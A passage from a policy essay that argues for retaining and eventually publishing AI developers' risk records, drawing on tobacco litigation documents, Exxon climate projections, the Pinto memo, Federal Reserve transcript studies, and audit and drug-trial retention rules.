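On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. NASA had seen foam come loose on earlier flights and had grown used to it. The board investigating the accident called Vaughan to testify, then hired her as a consultant and researcher. She wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited*. The board could compare the history of the foam with that of the O-rings because she had already reconstructed the earlier decisions from the files. NASA had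 not contacted her after her 1996 book came out, but it now asked for her advice on carrying out the board's recommendations.

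## Tobacco and Exxon documents

Because NASA is a public agency, a presidential commission could collect its papers on Challenger within weeks of the accident. American cigarette companies kept most of their research files closed for about forty years, until a state sued them and the courts forced the files open. Journalists uncovered Exxon's internal memos on global warming in 2015. Outsiders chose which of the tobacco and Exxon documents the public saw first, and the companies complained that the selection was unfair.

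### The Minnesota lawsuit

Smokers began suing cigarette companies in the 1950s, and for four decades the companies never had to pay them. In *Decades of Deceit*, Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) argue that the companies won by hiding their own research. The three represented Minnesota against the industry, so their account is partisan, but they identify each document by number and quote the judges' rulings at length. In a 1960 trial, the judge believed that the jury had sided with the industry because nobody had proved that smoking caused the plaintiff's cancer. R.J. Reynolds, one of the defendants, had in its files a 1953 survey by its own scientist Claude Teague, who found that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between smoking and cancer.

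In 1994 Merrell Williams, a paralegal, leaked about 4,000 pages from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. That August, Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the industry for the cost of treating smokers. Juries had tended to think that smokers chose the risk, but that reasoning did not apply to a state that paid their medical bills.

The companies first offered only the papers they had already produced in other cases. Minnesota refused, and discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records, went on for years. Brown & Williamson, which had produced 1,350 pages before 1994, produced more than four million. Philip Morris went from about 140,000 pages to more than six million, and British American Tobacco (BAT) from none to several million. The total reached about 35 million pages.

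Minnesota's lawyers also needed a way to search the papers. The companies' lawyers had indexed them in the 1980s, at a cost R.J. Reynolds put at $90 million, but refused to share the indexes. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick calculated that five lawyers working twelve hours a day would need nine years to read nine million pages at a minute each. He ordered the companies to hand over the factual entries, such as each document's date, author, recipient and title, without their lawyers' comments. The dispute lasted sixteen months and took eight court orders. An archive of AI risk assessments could publish this kind of index from the start, while the documents themselves stayed closed.

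### Research that went through lawyers

A client's confidential request for legal advice is privileged, so the other side in a lawsuit cannot see it. Privilege does not cover ordinary scientific research, and a client loses it by using a lawyer to further a crime or fraud. The cigarette companies claimed privilege for tens of thousands of documents, many of them scientific.

R.J. Reynolds withheld more than 2,500 research reports by one scientist, Frank Colby, who testified that his analysis of smoking and health was "channeled through the lawyers mostly". The company's list of withheld documents described one 1955 paper only as a report that a scientist had prepared at the legal department's request. The paper was released 43 years later. It was titled "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies" and contained no legal advice.

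Lawyers also influenced which research took place. The Council for Tobacco Research, which the industry funded and presented as independent, sent grant proposals it considered "dangerous" to a law firm before its scientific board saw them. One proposed to study how prenatal nicotine exposure affected rats. At R.J. Reynolds, a researcher looking for cancer-causing nitrosamines in smoke was told to leave his results in his lab notebooks and not to write a final report. Teague believed that the company's top lawyer had advised collecting and destroying his 1953 survey, though copies survived.

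A duty to preserve records covers only records that exist, so an archive for AI developers would need rules on which assessments staff must write. It would also need a rule that sending test results to a lawyer does not make them privileged.

The courts could not read every withheld document, so the companies sorted them into 14 categories, and a special master appointed to examine the privilege claims checked random samples. He recommended releasing four categories, about 39,000 documents. Judge Fitzpatrick agreed, and found that the industry's lawyers had abused the sorting process. On 6 April 1998 the US Supreme Court refused to delay the release, and the two sides settled on 8 May, just before the case went to the jury. Sampling might also suit AI developers' test transcripts, but someone outside the company would have to check how its staff sorted them.

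### Two discoveries in the files

In the spring of 1958 three British scientists, at least one of them from BAT, visited American universities, laboratories and cigarette companies to learn how widely people accepted that smoking caused lung cancer. They reported that everyone they met accepted it except one Yale scientist, who had no formal tie to any company. Ciresi and colleagues conclude that most American tobacco companies secretly believed it by then. The report doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it records the private views of the people the visitors happened to meet. But it shows that scientists close to the industry did not share the doubts its lawyers raised in court two years later.

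In 1973 R.J. Reynolds studied why Philip Morris's Marlboro was catching up with its own Winston brand. Its scientists found that ammonia made Marlboro's smoke less acidic. Less acidic smoke contains more "free" nicotine, which is not bound to acids, so smokers absorb it faster and feel a "kick". The scientists thought Philip Morris was doing this deliberately. That was a competitor's inference, so the study is better evidence about R.J. Reynolds than about Philip Morris. R.J. Reynolds soon changed its own cigarettes to make their smoke less acidic too.

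Both papers became trial exhibits. More than 500 peer-reviewed studies have drawn on the collection, according to *One final look inside the archive that exposed Big Tobacco* (Carrier, 2021).

### The 2006 judgment

The US Department of Justice sued the tobacco companies for racketeering in 1999, accusing them of a joint scheme to defraud the public. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, so the government had to show what company staff believed while the companies were denying the danger of smoking. "It never would have happened if we didn't have those documents," Sharon Eubanks, who led the case, told Carrier.

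In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared tobacco companies' internal papers with their public statements on disease, addiction and "light" cigarettes, and ruled that the companies had conspired to mislead the public. The Department of Justice (2003) had argued in its proposed findings that lawyers recommended which research projects to fund and that the companies approved their choices. Kessler also condemned the lawyers, writing that they "took shelter behind baseless assertions of the attorney client privilege" (quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*).

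In July 2004, Judge Gladys Kessler partly granted the government's request to punish Philip Morris for destroying evidence. According to the Department of Justice, she found violations by eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level".

### A university as custodian

On 12 May 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received leaked papers of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. Glantz (2025) recounts in *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here* that the university put them online and that the company sued to stop it and lost. The papers, about 9,000 pages, became the UCSF Industry Documents Library.

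The 1998 settlements provided most of the rest. Minnesota's required the industry to pay for a public depository for ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Settles Minnesota Lawsuit for $6.6 Billion*. Later that year the companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. It required them to send their released documents to the Minnesota depository and post them on websites, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

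These duties had end dates. The companies could have removed the online documents in 2010, according to California Healthline's *UCSF Receives $15M Grant to Post More Tobacco Industry Documents Online*, so UCSF built its own copy with money from a foundation created by the settlement. MPR News reported in *Tobacco companies must keep turning over documents to Minnesota* (2006) that Kessler's judgment extended the companies' duty to supply the depository. A proposed court order in 2011 added $6.25 million for public access, according to Medical Xpress' *UCSF to receive tobacco papers, funding to improve public access* (2011). When the depository closed in August 2021, it held 28,455 boxes of paper, which were to be destroyed. Most of their contents were already online at UCSF.

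British American Tobacco shows what can happen when a company remains responsible for holding and preserving its own papers. In 1998 it agreed to open its depository in Guildford, England, to the public. UCSF (2004) complained that the company severely restricted access and refused to supply electronic copies. Glantz has accused it of spying on researchers who visited the depository.

In May 2025 the UCSF Industry Documents Library held 24.2 million documents and 136.5 million pages. By the end of the year it had more than 26 million documents, according to its director, Tasker, in *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*. Glantz puts the tobacco collection alone at 20 million in *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*. The rest includes papers from opioid, chemical and food companies. The library cannot compel anyone to hand over documents, and it has relied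 heavily on grants and settlement money. But the companies whose papers it holds cannot edit or close the collection.

### Exxon's climate projections

In 2019 the same library added ClimateFiles, a collection of papers from fossil fuel companies (UCSF Industry Documents Library, 2019). *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023), published in *Science*, drew on ClimateFiles and two other public archives. One belonged to InsideClimate News and the other to ExxonMobil, which was formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999.

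The researchers collected 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by the company's scientists. Twelve of these contained global temperature forecasts that the researchers could check. Seven were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and five were peer-reviewed papers from 1985 to 2003. The 12 documents contained 16 projections, because some gave separate figures for high and low emissions. The company's scientists had modelled 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research.

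Supran and colleagues tested each projection in two ways. They first compared its rate of warming per decade with the observed rate. But a model that predicts emissions wrongly can still be right about how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet, so their second test corrected for emissions by calculating how much warming each projection implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

This test uses radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, measured in watts per square metre. The forcing from a rise in carbon dioxide is 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the new concentration divided by the old one. Carbon dioxide rose from roughly 340 to 410 parts per million between 1982 and 2019, which gives a forcing of 5.35 × ln(410/340), or about 1.0. A doubling gives 3.7. If a model projected 0.5°C of warming for the 1982–2019 rise, it implied 3.7 × 0.5 / 1.0, or about 1.9°C, for a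 doubling.

The researchers called a projection accurate if the 95 per cent confidence interval for its difference from the observed warming included zero. They counted results both by projection and by data set (each separate graph or table).

| What they counted | Accurate on rate of warming | Accurate after correcting for emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 projections | 10 (63%) | 12 (75%) |
| 12 data sets | 10 (83%) | 9 (75%) |

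A forecast with wide error bars passes this test easily, and the two data sets that failed on the rate of warming had no error bars. The researchers therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's error with the error of assuming no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and a forecast worse than assuming no warming scores below zero. The 16 projections averaged 67 per cent on both measures, compared with 69 per cent for 18 academic and government models from the same period. The earliest projection, from 1977, predicted too much warming and scored below zero on the second measure. As with the Canadian intelligence forecasts, researchers could score these projections because the forecasters had written down numbers.

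Some of the science was public. The projection with the highest score, 99 per cent on the rate of warming, appeared in a 1985 US Department of Energy volume. The internal memos are further evidence of what managers were told. A 1982 briefing with a warming forecast, which Exxon marked as proprietary, circulated widely among them. Yet in 1999 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation".

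ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon Knew" are wrong, and that critics have recast honest internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. It also points to its long record of published research, which is evidence against the charge that it hid the science, but not against the charge that its executives disparaged methods its own scientists were using. "Knew" is a strong word for a forecast, since nobody in 1982 could be certain which projections would prove right. Supran and colleagues show that the company's scientists understood the problem about as well as outsiders did, not that they had better information.

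Two of the three researchers have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies and disclosed this in the article. Other scientists can repeat the calculations, because the documents are public and the method comes from an earlier study of academic models.

### The Pinto memo

Rear-end collisions could rupture the Ford Pinto's fuel tank and start a fire. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford waited eight years to make the car safer because it had concluded, from an internal analysis that put a dollar value on human life, that the changes were not worth the cost.

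The famous document is a 1973 Ford paper, *Fatalities Associated with Crash Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires*. Ford's staff estimated that a safety improvement would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. They valued a death at $200,000, a serious burn at $67,000 and a vehicle at $700, for a total benefit of $49.5 million. Fitting an $11 part to 12.5 million vehicles would cost about $137 million.

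Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected the story in 1991 in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. Ford had written the paper for the federal car safety regulator, which was considering a stricter rule on fuel leaks. The paper dealt with leaks in rollovers, not rear-end fires, and it covered American cars in general. The regulator had supplied the value for a death. Even without Schwartz's research, a careful reader could have noticed that the paper's 12.5 million vehicles far exceeded the roughly two million Pintos on the road. According to WardsAuto, one of its writers repeated the story of the exploding Pintos until a Ford manager directed him to Schwartz.

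The correction does not clear Ford, since the fires were real. By 1978, federal investigators had counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires, far fewer than the 500 that Mother Jones had estimated. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, counted six more deaths after the recall that June, before parts arrived to repair some 2.2 million vehicles. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of criminal charges over three of those six deaths. The center still publishes the document as *Ford Pinto Cost/Benefit Memo*.

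To prevent this kind of misreading, an archive needs to keep each document's covering letter, date and list of recipients, along with the request it answered, the exact products it covered and the source of each figure. The same table weighing the cost of an AI safeguard against expected deaths could be a company's reason for leaving the safeguard out, or its answer to a regulator that had asked for the calculation.

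Archivists try to keep papers in the order an office filed them, because the documents filed around a paper often make its purpose clear. The tobacco papers reached Minnesota's lawyers out of order. One of the lawyers, Roberta Walburn, told Carrier that they looked as if someone had thrown them off Minneapolis's tallest building and scooped them up.

### What lawsuits leave out

Six of Minnesota's lawyers read the tobacco papers one by one, looking for evidence against the companies, and less than 2 per cent of the documents reached the trial. The CDC's *About the Minnesota Select Set* describes a collection of 380,000 pages that Minnesota's attorneys picked from 27 million. A historian who read only those pages would see the industry as its opponents did.

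The tobacco industry complained that the lawyers had "cherry-picked" incriminating documents. The special master rejected the complaint because the companies neither disputed what the documents said nor offered others from their own files to show that the selection was unfair. ExxonMobil could likewise publish any old internal forecasts of little or no warming. This is a good argument against a company that holds all the files, though it might also stay silent for fear of what else a wider release would reveal.

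Keeping the whole collection of tobacco documents let researchers find evidence that had little to do with the claims in Minnesota's lawsuit. Monique Muggli, a lawyer at the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, spent years searching the documents by keyword in the Minnesota warehouse. She was on a team that found extensive industry efforts to undermine the World Health Organization.

Even the full 35 million pages held only what Minnesota had requested from the companies it sued. They also came too late for many smokers. R.J. Reynolds could have published the 1955 lung cancer report nine years before the US surgeon general concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, but the report stayed closed until 1998. Lawsuits have begun to bring out AI companies' records too, much sooner after the events, but plaintiffs still choose which records to request.

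Lawsuits over harm also leave out companies whose products turned out to be safe. If a company's scientists warned of a danger that never appeared, nobody had a reason to sue, and any memo they wrote is probably still in the company's files, if it survives. A library built from lawsuits therefore cannot show how often such warnings prove wrong.

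## Federal Reserve transcripts and the effect of delayed release on candour

Most of the people who wrote the tobacco and Exxon papers did not expect strangers to read them, but staff at an AI company with an archive would know from the start that their words would one day be public. The main objection to an archive is that this would make them less frank. In 1993 the senior officials of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, learned that staff had kept transcripts of their private meetings and that the public would soon read them. Economists have since compared what the officials said before and after.

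### The transcripts in the drawer

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Nineteen policymakers take part in its eight regular meetings a year: the seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks. All of them speak, but only 12 vote at a time.

Until 1976 the committee released a detailed memorandum of each meeting after five years. In 1975 David Merrill, a law student, sued for quicker access, and after a court ruled against the Fed, the committee stopped producing the memoranda. Its official reason, repeated in a 1992 Federal Reserve memo, was that the benefits did not justify the cost. Notes on the Crises (2026), a newsletter, attributes the decision to fear of forced disclosure, and the timing supports that explanation.

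Staff still taped the meetings to help them write short official minutes. They recorded over the tapes but kept the typed transcripts. According to Notes on the Crises, the staff director Stephen Axilrod asked permission to destroy the transcripts, nobody would give it, and he went on putting them in a drawer.

By 1993 Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House Banking Committee, was demanding the release of video recordings of Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meetings within as little as 60 days. Most FOMC members learned on a conference call on 15 October that transcripts of the meetings existed. Four days later, 18 Fed officials gave Gonzalez's committee spoken or written testimony, and none of them mentioned the transcripts, according to The Texas Observer (1994). The Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, admitted soon afterwards that they existed.

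Greenspan warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed nevertheless agreed to release the old transcripts after five years, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings. Several members had thought three years would be enough. According to *A Corollary of Accountability* (Todd, 2016), a history from the Kansas City Fed, Greenspan and others chose five because they thought it was the longest delay the Justice Department would defend against a freedom-of-information request.

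### Why 1993 is a useful date

Researchers can rarely compare what people say in private with what they say for the record, because private talk usually leaves no record. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) has nearly complete transcripts of both. Until October 1993 most members thought their exact words would stay secret, and from November they assumed the public would read them. Pressure from Congress caused the change, which surprised most of the committee. Many of the same people spoke at meetings before and after the change.

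Economists call this a natural experiment, because an outside event changed people's conditions much as an experimenter might. But it had no control group, such as a second committee that kept meeting in secret, so anything else that changed around 1993 could have affected the results. At least four members had also learned of the transcripts earlier. If they had already become more guarded, the comparison would understate the effect.

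### Less disagreement with the chairman

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied the committee's meetings from 1989 to 1997. At these meetings, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the other members responded. The researchers used the transcripts to record whether each member disagreed with him aloud. They found disagreements that did not show in the votes, because members sometimes objected and then voted with him anyway.

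Meade and Stasavage found that members were less likely to object aloud after 1993, even after allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. As a check, they also examined members' votes. The Fed had published the votes all along, so the release of transcripts should not have affected them, and they found no effect in their statistical model.

The raw counts are less clear-cut. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) uses Meade's data but counts only voting members and leaves out 1993.

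| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
| Objections in discussion | 48 | 27 |
| Objections by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |
| Dissenting votes by governors | 16 | 2 |

Dissenting votes fell by 63 per cent and spoken objections by 44 per cent. These counts are not adjusted for economic conditions, so they don't refute Meade and Stasavage. But members already knew their votes were public, so something other than the publication of individual remarks may have been reducing dissent. Swank and colleagues thought members had begun to settle their differences before the meeting, which would reduce both kinds of dissent.

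### More preparation and more conformity

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) considered whether publicity might also have benefits. An official who expects outsiders to judge her may hide an unpopular opinion, which they called conformity, but she may also prepare more carefully, which they called discipline.

To measure what members talked about, they used latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats a topic as a list of words, each with a probability, and a speech as a mixture of topics. If "price" makes up 10 per cent of the words in an inflation topic and 1 per cent of those in a trade topic, a speech that is 60 per cent inflation and 40 per cent trade should use "price" for about 6.4 per cent of its words (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1). The software works backwards from the words in all the speeches to estimate the topics and the mixtures.

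Hansen and colleagues chose 40 topics, then used Meade's records to find which ones best predicted whether a member would disagree with Greenspan. From those topics, they could estimate how likely any member was to agree with him.

The researchers then compared how newcomers and veterans changed. If publicity affects members by making them worry about their reputations, it should change newcomers more, because outsiders have already formed a view of someone who has spent 20 years at the Fed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession. The main sample was the 19 members serving in late 1993, whom they followed from 1989 to 1997.

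Before the change, for example, members quoted an average of about eight numbers each per meeting when discussing the economy. After it, this figure rose by about four for newcomers relative to colleagues with 20 more years of experience. The table gives such shifts as a percentage of the earlier average.

| What changed for newcomers, relative to veterans | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
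|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | 48% more | 78% more |
| Time spent on data topics | 24% more | No clear change |
| Separate statements | No clear change | 34% fewer |
| Questions | No clear change | 52% fewer |
| Estimated chance of agreeing with Greenspan | Not measured | 3.5% higher |

Members prepare their remarks on the economy in advance, and in those remarks the newcomers used more data and covered topics that their colleagues did not. The debate on interest rates is more spontaneous because members have to respond to the chairman's proposal. The newcomers spoke less often there and kept to fewer topics.

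The fall in questions is better evidence that newcomers became cautious than the rise in their agreement with Greenspan. That rise was only about three percentage points, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used 70 topics instead of 40, or when they used Meade's original records of dissent.

To judge the net effect, Hansen and colleagues measured influence with a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. A member scored highly if colleagues, especially influential ones, later took up the same topics. Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 per cent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity, but cautioned that this did not prove monetary policy had improved. The method also can't detect what people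 held back, since Greenspan could have taken up a newcomer's well-researched point without hearing the doubt she kept to herself.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) tried to estimate whether publicity improved members' advice. It covered 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008 and also found less disagreement after 1993, mainly among governors. In its model, members have imperfect information, personal leanings towards higher or lower rates, and a wish to look competent and unbiased. Publicity made correct recommendations more likely overall because members suppressed their leanings, though it helped in recessions and did harm in booms.

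That result favours release, but it depends heavily on the model used to infer which recommendations were correct. Iaryczower and colleagues also treated every meeting before November 1993 as secret, although in the early 1970s the Fed was still releasing detailed memoranda after a five-year delay.

### Other explanations

With only 19 members in the main sample, a few people's habits could affect the results. Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. Newcomers quoted 47.5 per cent more numbers about the economy after this false date, though the estimate was too noisy to distinguish from zero. The 48 per cent rise in the table, which is almost the same size, may therefore be partly chance. The test did not cast the same doubt on the other signs of better preparation, since newcomers' use of data topics and the numbers they quoted in the interest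 rate debate both fell after the false date.

Other things changed in the same years. In 1993 the economist John Taylor published a formula for setting interest rates, which may have made discussion at all central banks more technical. Comparing newcomers with veterans removes this influence only if both groups adopted the formula to the same extent. President Clinton appointed more academic economists as governors, but they were not in the main sample. From 1994 staff lightly edited the transcripts, according to the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts*, and they may have removed short interruptions. A quieter economy is unlikely to explain the fall in dissent, since the committee changed interest rates ten times in 1994–1997, compared with five in 1989–1992.

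Members also began to rely more on prepared statements, which can be frank but can't respond to a point a colleague has just made. In the debate on interest rates, the average member used 30 per cent more words after 1993 but made 16 per cent fewer separate statements. The editing may explain some of this change, but Todd thought even a casual reader would notice the more formal tone.

Some of the substantive debate may have moved out of FOMC meetings. Greenspan had predicted that publicity would lead to private conversations beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled in his memoir that Greenspan visited governors individually before meetings to explain his views. Later the governors discussed policy at a board meeting the day before, without the Reserve Bank presidents, and Meyer found that discussion a much more genuine exchange than the FOMC meeting.

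The voting record fits his account. Governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four came after 1993, according to Calomiris (2020). Reserve Bank presidents, who did not attend the board meetings, dissented 72 times from 1994 to 2013. When Hansen and colleagues dropped the governors from their sample, their main results became stronger, so private meetings among governors can't explain the change in the presidents' behaviour. Nobody knows how much governors settled privately before 1993, because those conversations were not transcribed either.

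### The Bank of England's two days

In 2014 Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, reviewed how the Bank of England published its interest rate discussions. Members of its Monetary Policy Committee had developed a habit of debating freely on the first day of a meeting and reading out prepared explanations of their positions on the second. In August 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years. It does not publish the first day's debate.

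Hansen and colleagues thought this arrangement made sense because members do their thinking before the second day, so publicity should encourage them to prepare better arguments without discouraging debate. They based this prediction on the American results and did not test it in Britain.

The disadvantage is that the public will never see how members changed one another's minds. The record of the Challenger launch has a similar gap, since investigators had only memories of the half hour in which Thiokol reversed its advice. An AI company that released only its decision memos might protect frank discussion, but later readers would not know whether a manager had talked an engineer out of an objection. The company could still keep records of its internal debates in a closed part of the archive.

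### From central bankers to company employees

A written risk assessment resembles the FOMC's prepared remarks on the economy, because staff write it in advance and base it on data. The Fed's experience suggests that such documents could be more thorough if their writers expect them to be released. A meeting about whether to release a model is more like the interest rate debate, and junior people there might ask fewer questions. The Fed's five-year delay did not prevent that effect. It protected the financial markets, but many members could expect to still care about their reputations five years later.

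AI companies also have more ways than the Fed to avoid making a record. The FOMC has to meet, and its staff tape what members say. An AI company's staff can discuss a worrying test result by phone and never write the assessment, much as the Fed stopped writing its memoranda in 1976.

The Fed studies reveal little about how fear of lawsuits affects candour. FOMC members mainly risked embarrassment, and governors serve terms of up to 14 years. A safety researcher at an AI company could lose her job over a memo, and a plaintiff could use the memo as evidence against her employer. Legal protection for frank reports might reduce the risk to the employer, but these studies can't show by how much.

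AI company staff also have less privacy to lose than FOMC members did. Before 1993 most members believed that outsiders would never read their exact words, whereas AI company staff already know that a court could demand their messages. An archive would still make later reading more certain, and would expose the files of projects that nobody sued over.

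## Record retention rules for auditors, drug trials and frontier AI

The Fed's old transcripts survived because nobody would give permission to destroy them. Auditors and drug companies, by contrast, must by law keep the records behind their judgements for a minimum time, called a retention period. Since 2025 several governments have also set retention periods for frontier AI developers. These periods are much shorter than the European one for drug trials, and the rules cover much less than the American rule for auditors.

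### Arthur Andersen and Enron

In 2001 Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, and it audited Enron, an energy company. On 16 October Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, soon began asking questions. Andersen's written policy required staff to keep one central file with only the papers that supported the firm's work, and to destroy nothing once someone threatened a lawsuit. On 23 October David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, told his team to follow the policy. According to the indictment, they shredded tons of paper. They stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC formally demanded the firm's records.

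A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction in June 2002. The firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, stopped auditing public companies that August.

On 31 May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. Prosecutors had accused the firm of "corruptly" persuading staff to destroy documents to keep them out of an official proceeding. The trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if the firm sincerely believed its conduct was lawful. The Supreme Court held that the jury had to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong and had a particular proceeding in mind. Chief Justice William Rehnquist noted that businesses commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government. The Court did not find Andersen innocent, and prosecutors decided against a second trial.

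The case against Andersen depended on proving what its staff were thinking when they told others to shred documents. A retention rule avoids much of that difficulty because a regulator can act on a missing file without proving why it is missing.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, required auditors of public companies to keep their working papers for five years. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully failed to do so faced up to ten years in prison. The act also made it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that had not yet begun. In 2003 the SEC lengthened the retention period to seven years.

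The SEC's rule covers memos, emails and other documents that contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data about the audit. Auditors must keep documents that contradict their final view on a significant matter, and records of how they settled professional disagreements. Andersen's policy had been to leave such papers out of the file. The board that Sarbanes-Oxley created to oversee auditors also requires them to keep a file that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could understand.

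The public has no legal right to read an audit firm's working papers, and the firm may destroy them after seven years. The oversight board's inspectors read samples, and the board publishes part of each inspection report. It withholds any criticism of a firm's quality controls for 12 months, then publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem.

### The files of Study 329

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which took effect in January 2022, requires drug companies and the doctors who run their trials to keep each trial's master file for at least 25 years after the trial ends, up from a general minimum of five years. The file contains the documents an inspector needs to check how the researchers ran the trial and whether the data are sound. It must stay complete and legible, and any changes to it must be traceable.

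An antidepressant trial shows what researchers can learn from old files. Between 1994 and 1998 SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested paroxetine on 275 adolescents with major depression at 12 North American centres. Staff randomly assigned each patient to eight weeks of paroxetine, an older drug called imipramine, or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* (Keller et al., 2001) reported that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective".

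The researchers' protocol, a plan written before the trial, named two main measures of success and six secondary ones. Paroxetine did no better than the placebo on any of them by the usual statistical standard. *Clinical trials and drug promotion* (Jureidini and colleagues, 2008) reports that the company tested at least 19 further measures, and that paroxetine beat the placebo on four of the 27. If 27 tests are independent, a useless drug has a 75 per cent chance of passing at least one at the usual 5 per cent threshold (1 − 0.95^27). These tests all measured depression, so they were not independent and the exact odds are unknown. But a reader who saw only the four successes would badly misjudge the drug.

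*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury and colleagues, 2015), published in the medical journal BMJ, went back to the files and analysed the data as the original protocol required. The table gives the fall in each group's average depression score after eight weeks.

| | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 93 | 95 | 87 |
| Fall in score | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 9.1 to 12.3 | 7.4 to 10.5 | 7.5 to 10.7 |

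Patients on paroxetine improved by 1.6 points more than those on the placebo, but the protocol had treated four points as the smallest difference that mattered. If neither drug worked, differences this large among the three groups would appear about one time in five.

The files also showed more harm from the drug than the 2001 paper had reported. That paper listed five paroxetine patients with serious "emotional lability", a label that covered suicidal thoughts and gestures. Le Noury and colleagues found suicidal or self-injuring behaviour in 11 of the 93 patients on paroxetine, and in no more than two of the 87 on placebo.

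Keller's group replied that it had chosen the extra measures before anyone knew which patients were taking which drug. Le Noury and colleagues could find no document that gave a scientific reason for adding them. A dated analysis plan in the file would have settled much of the dispute. Some members of the reanalysis team disclosed that they had worked as expert witnesses or advisers for people suing drug companies.

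GSK let the team read the patients' case report forms only through a remote computer system. The forms ran to about 77,000 pages. Reading the forms for 93 patients took about 1,000 hours, and roughly a thousand pages were missing.

The reanalysis did more to correct a published paper than to reveal a new danger. British regulators had already advised against paroxetine for under-18s in 2003, and in 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to US charges that included promoting the drug for use in children.

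The 25-year rule did not apply to these files, since the trial took place in North America long before the rule existed. They became public partly because New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004 for concealing the results of its trials in children. The settlement required the company to publish its trial reports. If GSK's only duty had been to keep the files for five years, it could have destroyed them all in 2003, the year before the lawsuit.

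### What frontier AI developers must keep

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies sign the code voluntarily, and following it helps them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's law, SB 53, in full. The New York State Legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, then replaced its contents with the *Transparency requirements* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set national rules.

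None of these rules sets a date for opening any record to the public. The public gets summaries and redacted documents, and the developer may delete the rest when the retention period ends.

| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long | Who else may read it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, evaluations | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and results, and its safeguards | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market | The EU's AI Office, on request | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
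| EU code, incidents | Information about serious incidents | At least 5 years | The AI Office and national authorities, through reports | Nothing |
| EU code, decisions | "Key decisions" in the risk assessment | No period stated | The AI Office, on request | Nothing |
| California SB 53 | Text that the developer redacted from published documents | 5 years | No right of access stated | The redacted document |
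| New York, 2025 text (repealed) | Test records and the unredacted safety protocol | While the model was deployed, plus 5 years | State officials, for the protocol | The redacted protocol |
| New York, 2026 text | Text that the developer redacted from published documents | 5 years | No right of access stated | The redacted document |
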